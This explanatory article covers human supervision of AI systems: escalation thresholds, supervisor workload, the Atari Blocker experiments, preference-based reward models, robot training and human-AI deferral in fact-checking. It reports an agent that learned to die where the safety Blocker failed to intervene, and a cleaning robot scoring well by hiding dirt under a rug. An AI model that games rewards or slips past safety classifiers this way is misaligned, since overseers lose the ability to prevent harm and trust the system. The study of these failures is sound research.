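# Human supervision of AI systems that lack information: how it works, what it costs and how it scales

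## When a system should ask a person, and what asking costs

Human supervision of AI systems means that people give information, approval or correction to a system that otherwise works on its own. Engineers speak of a *human in the loop* when a person steps in before or while the system acts. Supervision is needed because a learned system keeps meeting cases that its training data, instructions or sensors do not settle. It can then guess, stop, or pass the question to a person, which is called *escalation*. People have limited time to answer such questions, and that time does not increase when a company adds more machines.

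An office-cleaning robot should throw out a candy wrapper it finds on the floor but put aside a phone. For objects in between, it could ask the staff whether anyone has lost something, but it cannot ask about every pen. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used this robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to illustrate five research problems about accidents. They named the problem of making do with infrequent checks *scalable oversight*.

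### What the system lacks

The robot may have had too little training data for the object in front of it. If its designers trained it on wrappers, cups and phones, its classifier's output for a hearing aid is close to a guess. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) estimated this sort of gap in *ThriftyDAgger* by training several copies of a robot's control program on different samples of the same demonstrations and measuring how far the copies' outputs diverged. Wide divergence marks a situation that the demonstrations did not cover. A person helps by showing the right action, which then goes into the next round of training.

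The missing information can also be a goal or preference that nobody stated. Some offices want yesterday's newspapers thrown out and others keep them for a week. General training data can't show which kind of office a system is working in, but records sometimes can. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for software agents that operate a phone for a user, separates details that an agent can infer from the user's past activity, such as a habit, from details it can get only by asking, such as the occasion for today's request.

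Finally, the robot may lack a fact that it cannot observe. If an old phone lies beside the bin, for example, a camera image can't show whether its owner dropped it or threw it away. Asking a person is only one way to get a missing fact, and often a wasteful one. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that lets an object slip because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slick. Classifiers using camera images levelled off at about 55% accuracy in naming the cause. A classifier using force readings from the arm's wrist and gripper reached 99%.

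When a system is unsure what to do next, it may not know what the user wants or it may be missing a fact, and the two are easy to confuse. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them. The program generates several plausible readings of what the user wants and, for each reading, a probability distribution over next actions. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent for a "later" flight. If the agent would clearly choose the evening flight under one reading and tomorrow's under another, the doubt comes entirely from disagreement between readings, and the agent should ask the customer. If the same two flights are equally likely under every reading, asking the customer won't help, and the agent should check the booking system. The entropy of the averaged distribution, a measure of its total uncertainty, is exactly the sum of the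 disagreement between readings and the average uncertainty within them.

Li and colleagues examined 19,022 decision steps from a customer-service benchmark and traced 89.1% of cases to facts about the world and 10.9% to the user. That ratio surely depends partly on the setting, since an airline's database holds most of what its agents need. But it suggests that a system that always asks a question when in doubt will bother people with things it could have looked up.

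Systems also differ in whether anyone finds out that information was missing. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies what software agents do in that situation: ask and wait, ask while continuing to work, continue and flag the assumption they made, continue without flagging it, or silently leave out the part that depended on the missing information. An unflagged assumption takes none of the supervisor's time until it turns out to be wrong.

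### Oversight too expensive to give every time

Amodei and colleagues observed that what people care about is usually slow to measure. For the cleaning robot, it might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody will do that after each training run, so designers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on that signal can score well by hiding dirt under the rug.

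Amodei and colleagues proposed a framework called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. In the semi-supervised version, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, though its designers still judge it on all of them. The visible rewards may fall on a random subset of attempts, or the system may request them where it would learn the most, which the researchers considered the more interesting setting. The obvious baseline is to learn only from the attempts with visible rewards, which is very slow. The challenge is to use the other attempts too and learn almost as fast as if a person had scored them all.

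One way is to train a second model on the scored attempts to predict the reward, then use its predictions in place of the missing scores. Another is to use the unscored attempts to learn how the environment behaves, which requires no scores. The robot can also learn a series of substitutes for the detailed inspection: the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection's result fairly well, and visible dirt predicts the answer. It also has to learn when each substitute stops working, as visible dirt does when the dirt is hidden under the rug. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes. A year later, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, 2017) described agents that learned Atari games and simulated walking from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

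Even a small fraction can require repeated human work. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on a reference site about AI alignment, points out that a set of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers, whereas a score for one system's answer applies only to that answer. If the system changes, it produces different answers, which somebody has to score again.

The phrase "scalable oversight" has since changed meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In its experiment, non-experts answered difficult test questions by questioning an unreliable chatbot, and scored about ten percentage points higher than the chatbot did alone. The experiment did not test how many chatbots one person could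 supervise. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the question of overseeing systems more capable than their evaluators to the 2016 paper. That reading is a stretch, because the staff in the office robot example are too busy to supervise the robot closely, not less capable than it.

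The older problem remained after its name came to mean something else. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for qualifying business agents before deployment, still treats supervision as a cost with a budget. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm people well before its difficulty does. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. They have AI-written code and experiments in mind, but engineers have worked on the question for robots and vehicles for decades.

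### Who decides when to call, and at what point

Supervision is *human-gated* when a watching person decides when to step in, and *system-gated* when the system decides when to ask for help. Hoque and colleagues, who call the latter "robot-gated", object that human gating requires people to watch continuously, so a small staff cannot supervise a large fleet. They add that people are not especially good at judging when a robot needs help.

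With system gating, no one has to watch constantly, but supervision depends entirely on the trigger, because a system that doesn't detect its own trouble won't call anyone. Unfamiliarity alone is a poor trigger because a familiar situation can still leave no room for error, as when a feeding robot moves a fork towards someone's mouth. ThriftyDAgger therefore calls a person when the situation is novel or when a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task drops too low. The operator states how often the system may call, say in 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold at the level that 1% of past situations exceeded. The *ask rate* is the share of decisions on which the system calls someone, or the number of calls per hour, and so it reflects a choice about staffing as much as a property of the robot.

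Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden as

burden = number of switches × (switching delay + length of the intervention)

If a person intervenes ten times for 40 seconds each, and switching in and out adds 20 seconds each time, the total is ten minutes, a third of it spent switching. Their program therefore sets stricter conditions for returning control to the system than for taking it away, which favours fewer, longer interventions.

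People can supervise a system during training, before it acts, or after it acts. During training, experts can say what they would have done in each state the learner reached, which is how the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the method DAgger. These corrections carry over into the system's later behaviour. Before an action, a person can approve or refuse it. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing software agents, gives the example of a purchasing agent whose orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager's approval. If no manager answers, the system refuses the order. After an action, a reviewer can compare the result with what should have happened. This catches errors that no one could have predicted from the request, but it can only prevent later ones.

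### The act-or-ask rule

When is a question worth its price? Pathak and Krishna work this out for the arm that dropped its object. Each possible cause has its own repair: squeeze harder for a weak grip, change the lift for a heavy object. They count costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong one costs 10, and the robot must then still carry out the right one, so the total is 11. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected cost of acting on it is

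acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

A question costs 3 for the interruption. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a useless reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, at the cost just worked out. So

asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have equal expected losses when 8.5p = 5, or p is about 0.59. Below that, the robot should ask. If the diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. Pathak and Krishna credit Howard's work on the value of information for the idea that a question is worth asking when the loss it is expected to avert exceeds the loss from asking it.

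With the other figures fixed, a question priced at c gives a threshold of (8 − c) ÷ 8.5.

| Price of a question, in retries | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | never ask |

In the same formula, the threshold also depends on how reliable the person is. A person who always answered correctly would raise the threshold at price 3 from 0.59 to 0.70. With the imperfect person, even a free question is not worth asking once p passes 0.94, because their definite answers are right only 94% of the time (80 out of 85). More expensive mistakes raise the threshold. If a wrong repair cost 100 instead of 10, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.91.

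The same comparison can include consulting another sensor. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested, diagnosed slips correctly about 31% of the time from images and 51% with the force readings added as text. Reading the sensor is weighted at half a retry. Asking a person is still the best option when a question is weighted at 3, but reading the sensor is better when it is weighted at 6.

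The rule's weak point is p, because it requires *calibration*, a match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The six open vision-language models in the study were not calibrated. On slips, Qwen stated a confidence of 50 out of 100 every time, while Cosmos-Reason2 stated 100 even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. The cost of a question did not steer their behaviour either. Whether a question cost 1 or 10, Qwen asked on every episode and Llama on roughly a fifth to under a third of them. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision on accuracy measured in advance. The models were fairly small and were tested on 35 or 36 episodes per type of failure, and larger ones may do better. Still, *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from the instructions given to software agents, also found no robust mechanism in current agents for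 asking only when the answer is worth the interruption. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold to guarantee a success rate instead of minimising cost.

The person's 80% is also an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. Qwen's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% when the scripted answerer described what had happened in ordinary words ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers") instead of using the names on the robot's list of causes. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, so it treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or to declare as an assumption.

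### From one question to a fleet

So far the price of a question has been a fixed number. With many systems and few people it depends on how busy those people are. *Workload* is the share of their available time that requests take up:

workload = (systems × requests per hour per system × hours per request) ÷ supervisors on duty

Suppose 200 delivery robots each call for help once every two hours, and each call takes three minutes. That makes 200 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5 hours of work every hour. Ten supervisors on duty would be busy half the time. The average wait for a free supervisor follows from a standard queueing formula, which *SARC* applies to escalations, on the assumption that calls arrive independently and at random. Here is what happens to those ten people as the fleet grows:

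| Robots | Workload | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 1 second |
| 280 | 0.70 | 13 seconds |
| 360 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| 380 | 0.95 | 5 minutes |
| 400 | 1.00 | grows without limit |

Adding the last twenty robots does far more harm than adding the first hundred and sixty. Operators' performance also declines before they reach the limit the formula predicts. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. It also examines the usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can run, which is the time a vehicle can go unattended divided by the time it then needs, plus one. A robot that runs alone for 117 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention gives 40 robots per person, which matches the breaking point in the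 table. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times in a simulation of drones, the predicted number fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them.

Assuming that requests arrive at random is also optimistic, because one event can make many cars need help at once. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, gives an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and an event that stopped them all at once would produce more requests in that city than there would be operators in the country. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models driverless taxis whose requests arrive in groups, which takes more staff than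 an estimate based on average workload would give.

If the number of supervisors and the minutes per request stay fixed, the workload stays the same only if the number of systems multiplied by the ask rate does too. When a fleet grows from 200 robots to 2,000, each robot must therefore call once every twenty hours instead of every two. If the ask rate only halves, the company needs fifty supervisors on duty for each to be busy half the time. Sharing supervisors among robots, or one person among several software agents, can shorten waits but doesn't change the average workload.

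An ask rate can fall because the systems are right more often, because someone has lowered the threshold, or because a crowded queue has made questions so slow that guessing takes less time. The supervisors' screens look the same in each case. A robot that is right 40% of the time and stops asking at price 3 saves its supervisor an interruption but loses 1.6 retries on average, and supervisors can detect that loss only by counting errors.

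Better accuracy does not always mean fewer requests, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a READY comparison of two systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, about a third more. The system that needed less review was probably better at identifying the cases it would get wrong, and that skill may matter more than accuracy when the number of reviewers is fixed.

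## Game-playing agents trained under human supervision

A reinforcement learning agent normally learns that an action is disastrous by trying it. This is harmless in a video game but unacceptable for a self-driving car that could hit pedestrians. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to train an agent without any disastrous actions, and estimated how many hours of human attention it would take. They tested their method on three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, although doing so is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, a chase game, it must not lose a life on the first level.

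A person can prevent any of these catastrophes by changing one action just beforehand, so the supervisor did not have to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

### From a human blocker to a classifier

At first, the game runs slowly enough for a person to look at every frame. Before each move, the person sees the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward. The person allows any other action. The program stores every screen and proposed action, labeled "blocked" or "allowed".

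After 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and trained an image classifier, which they named the Blocker, on these labels. It scores each proposed action and blocks any that score above a cut-off. They set the cut-off low, accepting that the Blocker would stop many harmless actions, and could then raise it until the agent had enough freedom to learn. The person then left and the game returned to full speed. The Blocker checked every action for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, and it is designed to stay on.

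In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Agents without supervision caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The same Blocker, which took 4.5 hours of human work, can therefore protect any number of Pong agents, but preventing a second kind of catastrophe would take more human work.

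Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes heavily and letting the agent learn to avoid them. Catastrophes became rarer but never stopped during training. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no examples of what happens there, and further training gradually overwrites what it had learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes while it was learning. When the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices, it made no attempts.

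### Where the classifier failed

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. Maximising reward can therefore lead the agent to cause the deaths that the Blocker has to prevent. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths stayed rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the examples in the training data, and the Blocker did not intervene. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

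The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is 98% lower than the rate of 0.005 with no supervision, but it still means about 100 deaths per million frames.

The mislabelled frames were easy to fix. It is harder to fix the fact that the Blocker has no way to bring in a person when it needs one. The person checks every action until the day they leave and none after that, and the agent found the corner long after they had left. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the person back for further periods of supervision, or whenever the agent approaches an unfamiliar part of the game. But a program that decides when to bring the person back would also have to catch every new kind of catastrophe, which the Blocker failed to do.

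### Why rare catastrophes make labels expensive

The estimate of human time is a product of three numbers:

human time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the new agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. At those rates, collecting the examples takes 15,936 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The person would spend nearly all of that time on frames in which nothing was wrong, because they have to check every frame to find the attempts.

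A new agent makes mistakes constantly, which keeps the cost down. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, and the interval between attempts had grown to about 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculated what the same 120 examples would have cost if they had started with an agent that was already this careful:

| Agent | Frames per catastrophe | Frames to watch | Human time |
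|---|---|---|---|
| New | 166 | 20,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Already careful | 100,000 | 12 million | about 110 days |

The 110 days are 24-hour days, so a person working eight hours a day would need about 330 days. The better-behaved agent takes 600 times as long to supervise as the other one. This supervision only teaches a classifier to recognise a paddle near the bottom of a screen.

The same thing happens when the danger is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, an agent can die by walking off a ledge. Agents in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges, which the researchers estimated would take a year or more of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break. They concluded that the method as they had built it would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to anything more complicated.

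Agents that learn from fewer frames would reach the ledges sooner, but they would also stop making mistakes sooner, which would make examples rarer. The researchers therefore suggested using agents that look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them.

Even so, the classifier saved a great deal of work compared with watching throughout. In a shorter conference version, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) reported that labelling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. The second figure looks like a slip, because 5 million frames is 125 batches of 40,000, which would take 500 hours at four hours each.

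### Comparing clips instead of watching every frame

A month before the first version of that study, Christiano had described a much cheaper use of human time, for a different purpose. The aim was to teach an agent a goal that nobody could write down as a score. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. A *reward model* learns from these choices to assign a number to each moment of play. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model's prediction is

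probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the person's choices, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent practises continuously, using the model's numbers as its reward. This makes the method a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

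On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that could see the true score. Results were more uneven on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary training on the real score, because people gave the agent credit for getting close to overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. People also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

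Each answer took three to five seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In an Atari run, the clips covered 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. Christiano estimated that a run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. At those prices, there was little left to gain from asking fewer questions.

Comparisons take little human time partly because almost any pair of clips gives some information about what the person wants, so nobody has to wait for a rare event. Occasional errors by the reward model are also tolerable, because each loses the agent only some points, whereas a single error by a Blocker is a catastrophe. However, people judge what has already happened, so they can't prevent a first mistake.

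People also cannot give all their feedback at the start of training. When Christiano collected every comparison at the start, agents later behaved in ways that the reward model had never learned to judge. One Pong agent avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so the rallies went on forever. In the main experiments, people therefore kept making comparisons throughout training, but gradually less often.

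### Choosing which clips to show

With so few questions, it seems sensible to choose them carefully. Christiano trained three copies of the reward model, as Hoque and colleagues later did with a robot's control program. Christiano's program considered about ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it showed to a person, and chose the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. If the models give clip 1 a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred, the pair goes to a person. If all three give it a 50% chance, the pair probably doesn't, even though each prediction is as uncertain as possible.

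In some tasks this selection made the agent worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano called it a crude approximation and thought a better rule would estimate how much each answer was worth, the principle behind the act-or-ask calculation for the robot arm. The models may disagree about a situation that the agent rarely meets, or about clips that a person can't judge, and an answer would then help little.

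Developers later trained language models in much the same way, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. Researchers still dispute whether careful selection helps there. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that picks the prompts on which a model is most uncertain. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it won no more comparisons than random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did protect one small model from occasional collapses in its general abilities.

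Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a far more encouraging result in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched the performance an older method reached with 200,000. But the system also updates the model continuously as answers arrive and uses a different training rule, so selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction. Both groups used AI judges in place of people. The result from Oh and colleagues covers only one selection method, but it shows that a claim to have saved human effort needs a comparison with randomly chosen questions.

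A small robotics experiment makes the same point. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treat human attention as a fixed budget of questions. Their program, SPARQ, asks for help only if the robot's performance has got worse or has failed to improve for a set number of steps. It then has to wait before asking again, and it stops for good when the budget runs out. They tested it on a simulated arm that learns to pick up a cube, with a program playing the human:

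| When the robot asks | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and J H think this is because the task is so simple that help is about equally useful at any moment, but they argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly. That may matter to a tired supervisor. Even the robot that always asked used barely a quarter of the budget, so the experiment shows little about what happens when the budget limits how many questions a robot can ask.

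### Robots that train without a live supervisor

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system for training physical robots in which a person again watches all of the training. This operator takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. The robot learns from these corrections, and the operator steps in less often as it improves. Robots trained this way inserted memory cards and assembled a shelf with 100% success, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training per task. That is far less than a year of watching Montezuma's Revenge, but the operator has to be there throughout and start again with each new task.

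Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to replace the operator with a system, AutoSERL, that corrects the robot using the recorded path of one successful demonstration. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the stretch of path ahead of it, the system steers it back. If the arm stops making progress near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The corrections stop altogether once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of them. In one task where the researchers left the corrections on, performance peaked and then declined, partly because the robot had come to rely on them.

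AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. On five of them, it needed no more training time than HIL-SERL. The spoon task, for example, took 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. A person still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in these tests every attempt began from the same position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recording can't show a robot how to recover from many kinds of failure.

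That limit showed up when another team tested the system. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, compared four methods on five tasks:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.7% |

In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring it was supposed to move. AutoSERL returned the arm to the recorded path, and the robot reached the target without the ring. UniIntervene, an earlier system from the same laboratory as UniIntervene++, learns its recoveries from many past rescues instead of one demonstration. In their own tests, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that UniIntervene cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised success from 81% to 88%. UniIntervene++ learns during training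 when to let the robot continue, when to steer it back to a recorded path and when to hand over to a program written around the structure of the task. That program can reopen the gripper and try again.

Each team's method did best, or as well as the best, in that team's own tests, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The 0.77% also leaves out two kinds of human work. Preparing the task program takes effort that a count of control steps doesn't include, and success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the program. They also kept a human override as a safety measure. If the override is human-gated, somebody has to watch for a full hour of training, even though 0.77% of that hour is less than half a minute of steering.

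## Fact-checking where people judge only what the AI rater is unsure of

Nobody can check every sentence that a chatbot writes, so developers use AI systems to rate the answers of other AI systems. They then have to decide which of those ratings a person should take over. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule at Google DeepMind under which the AI rater decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. This is a form of *deferral*. *Complementarity* means that people and AI together do better than either would alone. According to the meta-analysis of 106 studies mentioned earlier, this doesn't usually happen.

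The task was to check facts in chatbot answers. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) said this task was chosen because people already find it difficult and because the right answer is less a matter of opinion than it is when judging quality.

### The AI rater and its confidence score

The test set was 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen feed the algae in a green lake. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

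The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that DeepMind trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

To get a confidence score, the program runs this procedure 50 times and discards the runs with formatting errors, which leaves about 33. The majority verdict becomes the rating, and the share of runs that agree with it becomes the confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61, which is below the cut-off of 0.62, so people judge the sentence. If 21 runs had agreed, the AI's verdict would have stood. Unlike the robot models, whose confidence was the same every time, this rater was fairly well calibrated.

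The human raters came from Prolific, a recruitment site, and had no special training in fact-checking. In the first experiment, 475 of them rated the whole set between them without help from the AI. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the researchers took the majority vote for each sentence.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 the AI was unsure of | The other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
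| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92% |

The last column follows from the other two. People did worse than the AI overall, but the combination beat both because people decided only the 14.6% of sentences on which they were better:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share) = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

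That is about 30 more correct ratings. At this experiment's pace of roughly 25 ratings an hour, the votes on the 280 sentences took about 61 hours of work, or two hours for each additional correct rating. Using a single rating per sentence would take less than a fifth of the work and give a gain of about 1.0 point, based on the 67.3% that individual raters scored on the same sentences in the next round. With either method, the work grows in proportion to the number of sentences. Checking a million sentences a day, with votes on the uncertain ones, would take about 4,000 people working eight-hour days.

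About 125 of the AI rater's roughly 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, which the rule never sends to a person. Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake the rater makes nearly every time. The trained Blocker had the same weakness when the Road Runner agent found its corner. The 1.6-point gain is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

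### When the combination stops winning

The formula contains nothing about how good people are in general. It depends only on the sentences that reach them. Here is what happens to 1,000 sentences if the AI rater improves:

| AI rater | Sent to people | AI right on these | People right on these | Extra correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 146 | 60.5% | 71.3% | +16 |
| More accurate on the same sentences | 146 | 70% | 71.3% | +2 |
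| Unsure of fewer sentences | 50 | 65% | 71.3% | +3 |
| Unsure only of sentences that people find harder too | 50 | 65% | 55% | −5 |

The first row uses the measured figures and the others are invented. They show that people add less as the AI gets better, even if people get no worse. The last row is the dangerous one, because asking a person when the AI is unsure would still seem sensible even though it makes the result worse.

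*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7% and people scored 28.4%. Over all 952 test questions, the best rules for deferring to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. There was little room for improvement, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the three tests of deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

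In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which AI still makes many mistakes, such as recognising lies, unsafe robot plans and sabotage by software agents. Over 3,957 questions, their 416 raters were about as accurate (62.5%) as Anthropic's model Sonnet (65.3%). Only the raters were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew whether to use the raters' answer or Sonnet's would therefore score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

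Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the AI's answer and people's across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of rater. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points lower than using only the AI or only people, whichever was better. A rule gains a point whenever it picks a person who is right over an AI that is wrong, and loses one whenever it picks a person who is wrong over an AI that is right. The confidence scores were not informative enough for the gains to exceed the losses. Adding a second AI instead of people would not have solved this, because Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people. A perfect choice between the two models would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% or 79% for a perfect choice between either model and people.

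Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study, also led both of these later ones, so a rival group's scepticism can't explain their less encouraging results. The DeepMind rater may have been a favourable case, because its score tracked its accuracy and the human raters could look up the answer.

### Which kinds of help made raters better

Seeing the AI's findings could help people judge the hardest sentences, but it could also do harm, because the AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's report, and one saw a "debate" consisting of two reports in favor of opposite verdicts.

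These are the scores of individual raters on the 280 sentences, for five of the groups:

| What raters saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
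| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. Only the quotations, shown without the AI's conclusions, raised overall accuracy by more than chance would explain. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped raters even more when the AI was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. This is *over-reliance*, a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A verdict shown with its confidence score, but no reasoning, also misled raters. Those who saw the debate or the bare search results may have ignored them.

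Every report carried a warning that it could be misleading. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Neither the warning nor the bonus prevented over-reliance.

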